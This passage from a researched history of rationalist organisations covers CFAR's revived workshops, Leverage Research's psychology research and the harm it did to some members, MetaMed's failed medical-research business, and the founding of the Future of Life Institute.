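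Lightcone's management has said that Lightcone had already spent the FTX money or promised it in contracts by the time the fraud became clear. Lightcone then asked its two largest funders for money to repay the creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to keep going. It is unclear how much the creditors eventually got back.

### The new workshops

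CFAR held four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then stopped again. In June 2025 it taught a three-day course at a summer camp, and from 5 to 9 November it ran its first full workshop in three years. It held another near Austin in January 2026. About two thirds of the material is from the old workshops. CFAR now charges between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income. It now calls itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality to avoid suggesting that it is the only one.

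Salamon says she has changed how CFAR treats people. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she writes that she used to be frightened about AI all the time. She paid most attention to guests who might work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's ideas. Many staff worked more than sixty hours a week and suffered for it. All the instructors now work part-time, and she wants participants to test ideas for themselves instead of deferring to the instructors. CFAR no longer asks for money on the grounds that it will reduce the risk from AI.

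Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director for much of the late 2010s, doesn't think this is enough. He said in a comment under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going to the workshops. He argued that a retreat that encourages people to question their goals and habits makes them vulnerable, and that some staff had not always put participants' interests first. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had had no such problem. He would not give details, which makes the warning hard to assess, though Salamon admits part of what he describes. Other former instructors welcomed the return of the workshops.

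The workshops also lose money. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and Salamon expected four workshops in 2026 to lose about $130,600 in total. At the end of 2025 CFAR had $129,000 available, enough for about four months, and wanted another $200,000 in donations. It also owns a venue on the California coast that it could sell. By June 2026 CFAR had held only one of the four workshops, and it announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October. If the new approach can't pay for itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

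## Leverage Research

Leverage Research also set out to change how people think, but it worked mainly on its own members and kept most of its findings private. Geoff Anders, who had studied philosophy at Rutgers University, founded it in January 2011. At first the members lived and worked in shared houses, in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. The project had about 45 people at its largest. Anders dissolved it in June 2019, but a much smaller institute continues under the same name.

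### A plan with nearly 300 steps

The journalist Sam Frank met Anders in July 2013 at a CFAR workshop, where Anders was teaching goal factoring. Frank's Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015) describes Leverage's plan for improving the world, which had nearly 300 steps. One of the first was "Discover a sufficiently good philosophical method". In a later step, more than 2,000 benevolent people would gain enough power to guide the world. The plan ended with "We have an optimal world" and "Done."

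Leverage Research's published history of the project (2023) explains how a small group hoped to achieve so much. If researchers understood people better, they could use that knowledge to improve themselves, including their ability to study people, and then learn still more. I. J. Good had imagined a similar loop in a machine. The result depends on how much each round adds. If the first round made researchers 10 per cent more productive and every later round added at least as much, their productivity would grow without limit. But if each round added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never go far above 20 per cent.

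Leverage spent three and a half years looking for a promising place to start. It ruled out building general AI as too risky, and intelligence-enhancing drugs as unlikely to work soon. It also experimented with sleep. Anders left the CFAR workshop early on the Saturday night to supervise staff who were trying to live on three hours' sleep a night and three twenty-minute naps a day. According to Frank, Anders was already on a reduced sleep schedule and worked 105 hours a week. Leverage later decided that improving sleep was too difficult for the potential benefit. In June 2014 it settled on training people with psychological techniques, and turned down the offer of a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on that work.

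### Connection Theory

The techniques grew out of Connection Theory, which Anders developed in 2008 to explain why people believe and do what they do. Researchers used it to draw charts of a person's mind, with beliefs and goals in boxes connected by arrows.

Suppose Priya keeps putting off applying for a promotion. A trainer asks what the delay achieves, and she says a rejection would show her colleagues she isn't very good. They draw a box for the delay, with an arrow to "avoid rejection" and another from there to "keep my colleagues' respect". The trainer looks for a belief to change, perhaps Priya's assumption that her colleagues would hear about a rejection. According to the chart, she will apply if she stops believing this.

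From 2014, Leverage combined charts with "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolves to tell the truth and then says whether they really believe a statement or its opposite. People who do this risk reporting a passing mood as a settled belief. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* based on interviews with ten people close to various rationalist groups, gives the example of someone who is briefly annoyed with their partner, reports not loving them, and might end the relationship as a result.

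LessWrong users doubted Leverage's Connection Theory from early on. Yudkowsky asked what it predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied, in effect, that it made no new general predictions, but that a detailed map of one person's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another user pointed out that anyone who spends many hours learning about a person will predict them better, whether or not the theory is true. Similarly, someone who applies for a promotion after a long conversation about it may only have needed encouragement. To test whether the theory itself helped, Leverage would have had to compare charting with equally long conversations that didn't use the theory, and it published no such comparison.

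Leverage's training differed from CFAR's workshops mostly in length and setting. CFAR's participants went home after a few days, while colleagues at Leverage worked on one another's minds for years, in sessions that could last six hours or more. Goal factoring, a single class at CFAR, could take many tens of hours in Leverage's version, which aimed to trace every goal back to motives that could not change.

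Leverage also trained some outsiders. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined its staff in 2019, shared a colleague's rough estimate that Leverage and its sister company, Paradigm Academy, had given brief training to about 400 people and in-depth training to about 60. The estimate appears in the comments on *Leverage Research* (2018), a critical Effective Altruism Forum post by a user called throwaway.

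### Who paid for it

Frank reports that Thiel funded Leverage but doesn't give an amount. Leverage Research attributes most of its support between 2012 and 2019 to "a small number of tech entrepreneurs" without naming them, so Thiel's share of the early budget is unknown. Leverage gave the only definite figure later, in its January 2023 history, where it put the Thiel Foundation's support at $135,000 a year "for the next few years", less than a third of its planned budget.

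The Thiel Foundation's gift was an exception to Leverage's own rules. In 2021, Leverage had limited donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, partly so that it would grow only as fast as the public came to understand its work. The foundation gives nearly three times the limit for organisations. Leverage defends the exception by citing shared values and the foundation's respect for its independence.

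The project's nonprofits spent $3.8 million in total from 2011 to mid-2019. That is cheap for 140 person-years of work, at about $27,000 each, although the true cost per person-year may be higher because some of those people may have worked for related companies that funded themselves. CFAR spent about $10 million between 2013 and 2019 alone. According to throwaway, who cited nonprofit filings, Leverage spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016 and an associated body, the Institute for Philosophical Research, spent another $310,000, for a combined average of about $466,000 a year.

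Leverage also received some money from the rationalists' other funders. By June 2022 it had received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mostly finances, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Leverage Research*. In 2013 Leverage raised $8,000 from a donor to the Singularity Institute. Leverage blames competition for funding for much of its conflict with the rationalists, but the $8,000 equalled only 0.6 per cent of the donations the Singularity Institute received that year. Doubts about Leverage's research and its secrecy probably contributed more to the conflict.

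### The first effective altruism summits

Leverage had more visible success as an organiser. It founded THINK, which helped start local effective altruism groups, and ran the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014. It then handed the summits to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and they became the EA Global series.

Hesketh-Rowe, who ran the Centre in 2018, explained in a November 2019 statement for Leverage why it had taken this on. Its leaders thought other organisations were doing too little to make the movement grow, and that fears of growing too fast were exaggerated. They held their own conferences and allied with people who agreed. Hesketh-Rowe apologised for this, writing that Leverage should have kept trying to work with the other groups even after its first attempts failed.

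Leverage's history does not list who attended the summits, so it is hard to say how far they brought investors and rationalists together. Leverage recruited from both the rationalists and the effective altruists, and stayed in touch with Thiel. In June 2021, Thiel, the economist Tyler Cowen and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison were keynote speakers at a workshop Leverage co-organised on obstacles to scientific progress.

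Recruitment caused much of Leverage's trouble with effective altruists. Leverage and Paradigm contributed staff to the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Leverage hired four of its 18 fellows. Leverage regards the programme as a great success and says participants enjoyed it. But two applicants described uncomfortable interviews in the discussion under throwaway's post. One recalled that the interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching belief reporting and then asked for unprepared thoughts about the future of humanity, which left the applicant feeling "humiliated and manipulated". The other also found the exercise disconcerting. An applicant can't easily refuse an interviewer who asks about their private beliefs, even if the interviewer means well.

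### Secrecy and collapse

In April 2012 Leverage began restricting what its members could tell outsiders. It feared that people might misuse its discoveries, especially if self-improvement began to compound. Caution made sense if the techniques were as powerful as its researchers hoped, but secrecy also kept away critics who could have told them whether the techniques were powerful. By August 2018, after more than seven years of operation, Leverage's website had seven blog posts.

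That year some of the researchers began studying how people affect one another without words, which Leverage now calls intention research. According to Brennan, members had come to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other signals. They first called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but many came to take the occult literally. Even deciding who should fetch the groceries could mean working around someone's beliefs about magic. Teams eventually fought each other with occult rituals.

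Leverage Research gives a less colourful account but agrees that the research did damage. It reports that the research divided the teams and seemed to harm some of the researchers, and that Anders then dissolved the project. Members got one month's notice, and some got a little money to tide them over. Leverage Research also blames weak management, saying that Anders could raise money and inspire people but had little experience of running an organisation. In her 2019 statement, Hesketh-Rowe had attributed the break-up mainly to coordination problems, because teams with their own plans did not want more central direction.

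The new Leverage, with about five staff, began studying the early history of science. It has published case studies of the discovery of electromagnetism and of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Unlike the old project, it intends to publish its work.

### What former members said in 2021

Public criticism grew after Anders began looking for new funding. In September 2021 an anonymous author published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong, arguing that the old project had been a harmful "high-demand group", one that takes over much of its members' lives. The author said they posted it then because of Anders's fundraising and a recent grant from Cowen's programme, Emergent Ventures. Leverage describes the post as one of several attacks on its reputation.

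The next month a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, wrote that her involvement in the psychology research between 2017 and 2019 had caused her serious psychological harm. Leverage accepts that she had bad experiences but disputes much of the substance of her essay. It opened an inquiry, whose April 2022 report concluded that members' experiences had generally been positive but that three to five of roughly 45 people had very negative ones. The report identified seven mistakes, including disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance of conflict and a habit of looking for psychological solutions to every problem.

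Three to five people would be 7 to 11 per cent of the group, a high rate of serious harm for a research institute. The true number could be higher, because Leverage was investigating itself and the unhappiest former members may have been the least willing to talk to it. The risk also varied by team, since some hardly took part in the psychological work.

Leverage says its former head of operations, Cathleen, was among those who had very negative experiences, but it calls her long December 2021 essay the most accurate account of the project. She defended the project's ambitions and believed it had made important discoveries. She also described how badly its collapse hurt people who had relied on Leverage for their friends, income, romantic prospects and life plans.

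### Why some groups went wrong

Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community and knows many of the people involved, tries to explain why a few groups became harmful while most did not. Former Leverage members told Brennan that there had been no single wrongdoer, so replacing one bad leader would not have solved the problem. A trainer might make a colleague cry in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks caused by a session she had undergone herself.

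The teams at Leverage had the same employer and many of the same beliefs, but they turned out very differently. One that helped start a cryptocurrency, Reserve, worked fairly normally, while those that spent their days examining one another's minds did much worse. Brennan argues that practical work corrects people's mistakes. Programmers can see whether their program runs, but when people spend ten hours discussing whether one colleague secretly resents another, there may be no way to find out who was right. The comparison isn't perfect, because steadier people may have chosen the practical teams.

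Isolation made mistakes harder to notice. Leverage provided many researchers with work, housing, meals, transport and something like therapy, and most of their friends and partners were also members. Each arrangement could be sensible by itself, but a researcher who began to doubt the theory would have to raise those doubts with people who were her colleagues, housemates and therapists, and she might lose all of them if she left. Teams also kept their research secret from one another, so members of healthier teams could not see what was happening elsewhere. Leverage rarely dismissed anyone. It moved people who were struggling or hurting others to another team instead.

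The example of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, suggests that people who want to save the world can live together without coming to harm. One resident was depressed and unemployed when he arrived, and in the mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up to study programming. He found the work exciting and made a career of it. He was vulnerable and had a sense of mission, much like people who came to harm elsewhere, but he was learning a skill that employers outside the house would pay for.

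Brennan also contrasts Leverage with CFAR, which tried out new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and kept those that seemed to leave people happier and better off. Brennan may give CFAR's testing too much credit, since Salamon herself later criticized it. The short sessions probably protected people more than the testing did, because a volunteer who disliked a technique could go home and forget about it.

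Brennan thinks beliefs matter too. Rationalists admire people who follow an argument to its conclusion and act on it, even when the action is strange. That helped some of them take Covid-19 seriously early, but it is dangerous when the argument is wrong and nobody outside the group can check it. Brennan's most extreme case is the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Brennan attributes the violence largely to an obscure version of decision theory under which members should always escalate when threatened, but found no former members who could confirm this.

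Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists form harmful groups more often than other people do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they don't, and that their failures merely make better stories. Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate and to have friends outside the group applies either way. Outsiders can also help people leave. Leverage members who went to rationalist parties often had to defend their employer all evening, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them.

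## MetaMed, the medical research company

MetaMed sold medical research to patients whose doctors had not been able to help them. Like CFAR and Leverage, it started from the belief that people who reason carefully can often improve on established methods. But MetaMed needed seriously ill people from outside the community to pay thousands of dollars for the results. It launched publicly in March 2013 and had closed by April 2015.

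### How the company began

Vassar had the idea for MetaMed while he was president of the Singularity Institute. Steve Jobs was ill with pancreatic cancer at the time, and Vassar imagined him bringing together Nobel Prize winners and doctors from around the world to study his case. Vassar told VentureBeat that MetaMed was an attempt to create that solution. The company resembled the plan he had described to GiveWell for subjects such as nutrition, but applied to one patient at a time.

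The company's exact start date is unclear, partly because its name kept changing. Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn, Curriculum Vitae* (2012), from May of that year, lists Tallinn as co-founder of Personalized Medicine from 2011. *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) confirms that Vassar left to help found the company after the October 2011 Singularity Summit. He officially gave up the institute's presidency in January 2012, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). A year later, MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) called his new employer Panacea Research. Deanna Pogorelc, who interviewed Vassar in 2013, dates the formal start to August 2012, when the seed money arrived, in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. The founders were therefore at work by late 2011, and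 the 2012 date probably refers to the funding.

Vassar and Tallinn founded MetaMed with Zvi Mowshowitz, who became chief executive, and the entrepreneur Nevin Freeman. Tallinn was chairman and also responsible for the technology. He was still supporting the institute, and gave it about $100,000 around the time of the 2011 Summit.

Reports also differ on who supplied the first $500,000. Harper's, VentureBeat and Pogorelc all attribute the whole sum to Thiel. TNW's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) describes a $500,000 round "led by" him, which normally means that others also invested. None of these reports names another investor, so Thiel probably supplied all or nearly all of the money.

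By July 2013 MetaMed had a team of more than twenty. If each person earned $50,000 a year, salaries alone would have used up the $500,000 in less than six months. The company must have had other investors, substantial fees, or staff who worked for little pay.

### Help from LessWrong

Many of the staff came from the rationalist community. Harper's describes young rationalists who had "cut their teeth" arguing on LessWrong. Sarah Constantin, a member of the founding team, later wrote a useful account of what went wrong.

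Yudkowsky also advertised the company to LessWrong's readers in his post *MetaMed*, writing that its researchers understood mathematics and statistics and that many had read LessWrong. He asked readers to "immediately" refer sick friends who could afford it, especially if ordinary medicine was failing them. He admitted that the service was expensive, but argued that such services would not become cheap unless someone paid for them while they were new.

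One of his examples was a woman who had lost a fingertip. Her hospital told her that nothing could be done, but she read a lot of research and found someone working on a treatment that let her grow it back. The story partly inspired MetaMed. It shows that a determined patient can sometimes find something a hospital has missed, but not how often this happens, because patients who search for months and find nothing are rarely used as examples.

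Some readers were uneasy about the post. One asked whether Yudkowsky should disclose that MetaMed and his own institute shared some backers. Yudkowsky had named Tallinn and Thiel and thought the connection was obvious, but he agreed to state it outright. Another reader said it mattered because MetaMed's investors would have more money to give to the institute if the company did well, and they might also be grateful for the publicity. Others, including one who wrote "It's spam, but it's our spam," supported the post because of the connection.

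LessWrong was a good place for MetaMed to find researchers but not clients, because the company's cheapest report cost $5,000, a seventh of the median annual income in the community's 2012 survey.

One reader asked whether people should decide in advance how much MetaMed's success or failure would change their opinion of LessWrong's methods. Vassar replied that they definitely should, but that others would have to decide how much. The commenter Gwern thought they would learn very little from the result, because more than 95 per cent of start-ups fail anyway.

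The bare fact that MetaMed closed is weak evidence against rationalist methods, and the reasons it closed matter much more. Suppose 5 per cent of ordinary start-ups succeed, and a reader thinks it equally likely that rationalist methods double this to 10 per cent or make no difference. The probability of failure is then 90 per cent if the methods work and 95 per cent if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, MetaMed's failure should lower the reader's probability that the methods work from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. Success would have raised it to 67 per cent.

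### From medical records to a report

A client discussed their needs with a case manager. MetaMed then collected their medical records, found them a doctor if they didn't already have one they liked, and helped them work out which questions to ask. Its researchers searched the published studies and assessed their reliability. The client usually received a ten-page report after about two weeks, written so that client and doctor could go through it together. According to Pogorelc, MetaMed sometimes suggested a blood test or genetic test that would help the analysis, and might design an experiment for a very complicated case.

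Suppose a client has had migraines for years and two drugs have failed to prevent them. It would be more useful to ask what has helped people who didn't respond to those drugs than to ask for the best migraine treatment, since that would mostly lead back to drugs she has tried. A researcher would look for trials with such patients and check how many people took part in each, who paid for it and whether anyone had repeated it.

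The researcher would also have to consider unpublished trials. If scientists run ten trials of a useless drug and journals print only the two with lucky results, someone who reads those two will think the drug works. Yudkowsky's post cited a drug company that had tried to confirm published findings before developing them further and had fully confirmed only 20.9 per cent.

Tallinn argued for the service in Xconomy's *The 600-Hour Data Dilemma For Healthcare*. He calculated that a doctor who spent five minutes on every new article about primary care would need 600 hours a month. That is 7,200 articles, and most of the roughly 730 hours in a month. He concluded that doctors should work with researchers, statisticians and mathematicians.

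His figures show that no doctor can read everything, but doctors don't need to, because most new articles give no reason to change a patient's treatment and specialists already summarize those that do. MetaMed had to find something useful that these summaries had missed.

### What a positive test means

MetaMed also offered to assess diagnostic tests, including their predictive value. The positive predictive value of a test is the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease. Yudkowsky claimed in his post that 85 per cent of doctors couldn't solve simple problems of this kind.

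Consider a disease that 1 per cent of people have, and a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. If 10,000 people take the test, these are the expected results:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
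| Don't have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people with positive results are ill, so the positive predictive value is about 15 per cent. Many people would guess 90 or 95 per cent. The test catches most sick people, but healthy people are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the positive results. A negative result is far more reliable, since only about one in 940 people who test negative has the disease.

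The answer depends on the patient. Suppose a woman's symptoms and family history give her a 20 per cent chance of having the disease before she is tested. Of 10,000 people like her, 2,000 would be ill. The test would be positive for 1,800 of them and for 400 of the 8,000 healthy people, so a positive result would mean an 82 per cent chance of disease. This was part of what MetaMed meant by personalised research, because the same result can justify an operation for one patient and only a second test for another.

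The same reasoning can also count against a search for unusual diagnoses. A statistician who had worked for several hospitals pointed out under Yudkowsky's post that patients with odd symptoms usually have an unusual form of a common disease. For example, a common disease might affect one person in 100 and produce the odd symptoms in 1 per cent of cases, while a rare disease affects one in 100,000 and always produces them. Among a million people, 100 would then have the symptoms from the common disease and ten from the rare one. Hospitals that treat the common disease first will fail some patients with rare diseases, but the statistician warned that changing this could harm dozens of typical patients for each rare case it helped.

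### What it cost, and what Vassar wanted to prove

MetaMed's cheapest service cost about $5,000 for 24 hours of research, or $208 an hour. This is close to the $200 an hour that VentureBeat gives for a senior researcher; it gives $400 for a doctor. Harper's quotes much higher prices, from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study. A price list that circulated online had four levels, from $5,000 to $1 million for original research, so Harper's was probably describing the more expensive ones. Insurance didn't usually cover these services, although the company's website mentioned financial aid.

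Vassar told Pogorelc that MetaMed was for people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medical care and were disappointed with the results. He told VentureBeat that gathering all the relevant data might add ten or twenty years of healthy life, and that he hoped to "humiliate" the American medical system into improving. He told Harper's that MetaMed was "not really about medicine" and that, although it could save many lives, what mattered was the signal it would send that reason works.

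To send that signal, MetaMed would have had to show outsiders that its patients did better than others. But a representative told LessWrong's readers that the company would publish nothing itself, though clients could publish their own reports. It had to protect patients' privacy, and it could hardly charge $5,000 for a report that it would then publish for free. One reader proposed a discount for clients who agreed to a public version, so that medical experts could point out mistakes and other patients could benefit. Without some such arrangement, outsiders might never have learned of any lives the company saved.

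### Why so few people bought

Mowshowitz blames the market. In *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing*, he writes that MetaMed assumed people would pay a small fraction of what life-saving information was worth to them. More than a hundred people told the company they believed it had such information or could find it. Most bought nothing. Those who did usually chose a much smaller project than their illness justified, and haggled to make it even smaller.

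Many clients were unhappy with their reports. MetaMed took over a year and more than forty cases to realise that clients were judging the reports by how expensive they looked. One client showed the staff an example of what the client had hoped for, a colourful, well laid-out packet of information that was completely out of date. MetaMed began to put more effort into design and into finding grey-haired doctors who could speak with authority. This raised its costs, so it had to charge more.

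Mowshowitz draws on Robin Hanson's theory that people often use health care to show others and themselves that they care and are doing everything they can, rather than to improve their health. If a man follows his doctor's advice and dies, he has behaved responsibly, but if he ignores it because of a start-up's report, his family may blame him for whatever happens.

This may well describe some of MetaMed's clients, but Mowshowitz goes too far in saying that the company "conclusively falsified" its original assumption. Someone can sincerely believe a report might save their life and still have good reason not to buy it. If a patient would pay $50,000 for a cure and thinks a $5,000 report has a 5 per cent chance of finding one, the report is worth only $2,500 to them.

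LessWrong readers worked through a similar case in 2013. One had a friend who had given up her job because of fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, and had tried many treatments without much success. She would gladly have paid $5,000 for near-certain relief, but not for another literature search. The reader estimated a 50 per cent chance that MetaMed would find something new and a 1 per cent chance that it would then help. The overall chance was therefore one in 200, so relief would have to be worth $1 million to her to justify the price. Someone defending the service thought that the first $5,000 of research had a 20 per cent chance of turning up something useful. On that estimate, relief would only have to be worth $25,000. None of the three had data from similar patients.

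Another, simpler explanation for the clients' interest in appearances is that they had few better ways to judge quality. A patient without scientific training can't easily tell whether someone has weighed fifty studies well, but can see whether the report is neat and whether a doctor with relevant experience signed it. These are poor guides to quality, so clients could have cared a great deal about their health and still chosen the wrong report.

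### Whether the research was good enough

Mowshowitz thinks MetaMed gave its clients the information they needed, though he admits that he is biased and that nobody will ever know for sure. Others doubt it. A doctor in a later online discussion thought the company failed because ordinary medicine is mostly good at healing people and MetaMed couldn't do much better.

MetaMed often compared itself with a busy doctor who has no time to read. The doctor in this discussion argued that its real competitors were organisations that review research for doctors. In Britain, NICE, a public body, employs experts to review the evidence on each condition and publishes its guidance for free. In the United States, many hospitals subscribe to UpToDate, a commercial service whose summaries are mostly written by researchers in each field. Both had far more staff than MetaMed and had started years earlier. The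 doctor had looked at some of MetaMed's sample reports and thought them clearly worse than NICE's guidance.

The hospital statistician had raised the same objection in 2013. UpToDate told its customers that over 90 per cent of American academic hospitals subscribed, so a patient could get a similar summary by asking for a referral to one of them. MetaMed's sample report on gout, from its most expensive tier, looked much like UpToDate's. The statistician had seen many alarming mistakes in hospital records, but they were usually ones that a literature review would not have prevented, such as a pharmacy delivering a drug late or nobody moving a patient to the right ward.

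MetaMed's supporters replied that new findings can take 17 years to reach ordinary practice, and that a service covering every disease has little reason to keep its pages on the rarest ones current. This argument is reasonable for unusual conditions but less convincing for gout, poor sleep and a common stomach infection, the subjects of the sample reports.

Constantin's *Personalized Medicine For Real* supports much of the criticism, drawing on her experience inside the company. She never saw doctors give a patient an obviously wrong treatment, except when someone short of money had to move to worse care. She also came to think that personalised treatment has little to offer most people with common diseases. Researchers seldom know enough about how genes affect a person's response to a drug, and where they do, doctors often already test for those genes.

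She thinks MetaMed did better at finding places where standard practice lagged behind the evidence. One example was gout, which the drug allopurinol controls better at higher doses than at the usual ones. Another was phantom limb pain, which some people feel in a limb they have lost. A mirror can relieve this pain by making the remaining limb appear to be in the place of the missing one. Several randomised trials supported the mirror treatment, but it was still not standard.

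Constantin mainly blames inexperience and a lack of focus. MetaMed was trying to improve the habits of healthy people, prevent medical errors, automate diagnosis, help patients into trials of new treatments and find cures for rare diseases, all with one small team. Some of these jobs needed expertise the team lacked. She was so embarrassed at being a layperson that she hardly dared approach prominent biologists and doctors. She later learned that experts often work with laypeople who bring money, organisation and curiosity.

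Her account is more convincing than Mowshowitz's because it explains more of what happened and is less flattering to its author. The doctor noted that founders would naturally rather blame their customers than their product. But the doctor's explanation also has a gap. The clients Mowshowitz describes agreed that the information was valuable and then offered much less for it. They did not say they could get the same thing free from NICE. People who preferred the free guidance might never have contacted MetaMed, so its staff would have heard mostly from those who didn't know about the guidance.

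The two explanations can also work together. If MetaMed found something important for only a few clients and couldn't tell in advance who they would be, the other clients paid $5,000 for a summary their hospital probably already had. They may well have found the report disappointing and wished it at least looked better.

### Too few cases to learn from

Tallinn gave a different explanation in April 2015. He said MetaMed had never handled enough cases to learn from its experience, so the cycle of feedback and improvement he had planned never started. Vassar had hoped to automate some diagnosis and to take on more minor complaints by about 2016, and both goals required more data.

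The arithmetic strongly supports Tallinn on one point. Suppose half of all patients with some condition improve under ordinary care, and MetaMed's advice would raise this to 60 per cent. That would be a valuable result. Statisticians usually want a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is then about

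(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. The middle bracket measures how much results vary from patient to patient. The last number is the square of the difference, so detecting a rise of only five points would take roughly four times as many people.

MetaMed had handled a little over forty cases after more than a year. At forty a year, it would have needed nearly ten years to reach 385 clients, and it would also have had to follow 385 similar patients who hadn't bought a report. With only twenty people in each group, it would have had about a one in ten chance of detecting the improvement. In practice, detecting it would have been even harder because MetaMed's clients had different illnesses, and a success with migraine is little evidence of how to treat cancer.

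Forty cases can still reveal a very large effect, such as a rise from 50 to about 90 per cent. The staff could also have learned from things that happen sooner and more often than recovery. They could have asked specialists to compare MetaMed's reports with UpToDate's without knowing which was which, or recorded how often a client's doctor changed the treatment after reading a MetaMed report. A hundred such comparisons might have shown early on whether MetaMed had an advantage.

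Tallinn's explanation also leaves out why there were so few cases. If clients had clearly benefited, some would have recommended the company to others, and the number of cases might have grown. The shortage made MetaMed's problems harder to fix, but it was probably also a result of them.

### Later attempts

Constantin thinks MetaMed should have concentrated on rare diseases. Patients and their families are highly motivated, genetic information often makes a difference, and a drug discovered for one patient can help everyone else with the same disease. Her model was the computer scientist Matt Might, who analysed his son's genome to find a treatment for the boy's rare disorder.

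Two later companies came closer to this than MetaMed had. Perlara reproduced patients' disorders in animals and looked for drugs that reversed them, while Q-State Biosciences did similar work with cells. Both had their own laboratories and biologists, which MetaMed never had. Perlara still went out of business, and its closure prompted Constantin to write about MetaMed. Better science evidently didn't guarantee enough income, and even an effective drug has a small market when a disease has only a few dozen known patients.

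Constantin also worked on MetaMed's attempt to automate diagnosis, which stalled because people had to define every problem for the program in advance. A patient who says she is tired might mean that she falls asleep at her desk, has weak muscles, or gets out of breath on the stairs. Each meaning points to different diseases, and someone would have had to write out these distinctions for thousands of symptoms. Constantin concluded that this took an impractical amount of expensive labour.

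Large language models have removed much of that obstacle. A patient can now describe her symptoms in her own words and get follow-up questions, such as what she means by "tired". By 2025, general AI systems could also search medical papers and write a report with references in minutes, for a tiny fraction of what MetaMed charged. The founders were right that such a service could exist and that machines would do much of the work, but they tried to sell it when each report still took a skilled person about 24 hours.

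For someone who would pay $50,000 for a cure, a $5,000 report is worth buying only if it has at least a one in ten chance of finding one, while a $5 report needs only a one in ten thousand chance. People's willingness to ask chatbots medical questions suggests that many who turned MetaMed down wanted the information, but not at that price or from an unknown company.

AI doesn't remove the other limits as easily. It can't find out how people with a particular gene respond to a drug if nobody has studied it. It could make Tallinn's feedback possible, since a service with millions of users could follow 770 patients with the same condition, but only if it recorded what happened to them and had a fair comparison group. The trouble with appearances may get worse, because MetaMed had to pay extra to make a report look expensive, whereas a language model can produce a polished, confident one whether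 or not its advice is right.

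## From rationality workshops to AI safety organisations

CFAR had little evidence that its workshops made people reason better, but it could point to what some participants did afterwards. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) describes thirteen alumni and three organisations in which alumni played a large part: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and an online platform called Arbital. For most of the thirteen, CFAR also guessed what they would have done if they had never attended a workshop.

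### From Citadel to Puerto Rico

When Victoria Krakovna attended one of the 2011 summer camps that led to CFAR, she had mostly read about rationality online and hadn't thought much about AI safety. That autumn she moved to Boston for a doctorate and looked up people she had met at the camp. Boston already had monthly LessWrong meetups. The group became busier and better organised over the next two years, as more of its members went to workshops and got to know rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

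In 2013 Krakovna, Jim Babcock and several others set up Citadel, a group house in Boston, after seeing similar houses in California and New York. The residents practised rationality techniques and discussed the most important problems facing humanity. Many of them wanted to work on existential risk.

In 2011 Tallinn worked on a conference with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. In March 2013 he attended a CFAR workshop, as did Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark. The four wanted to do more about existential risk but had not decided what to do. That autumn Tallinn and Tegmark visited Citadel, where they met Krakovna and a houseful of people willing to volunteer.

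These five founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, who came from the Boston rationalists, local universities and effective altruist groups. Citadel was the centre of their work. In 2016, an unpaid board and volunteers still did most of the institute's administration, according to its *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report*.

Their first big project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. About 80 people attended, including leading AI researchers from universities and companies and people already working on AI safety. The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the first draft came from Tegmark, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey, one of its own staff. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the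 letter, as did DeepMind's founders. By January 2017 it had more than 8,000 signatures.

Musk attended the conference and soon afterwards gave the institute $10 million for research. He explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them.

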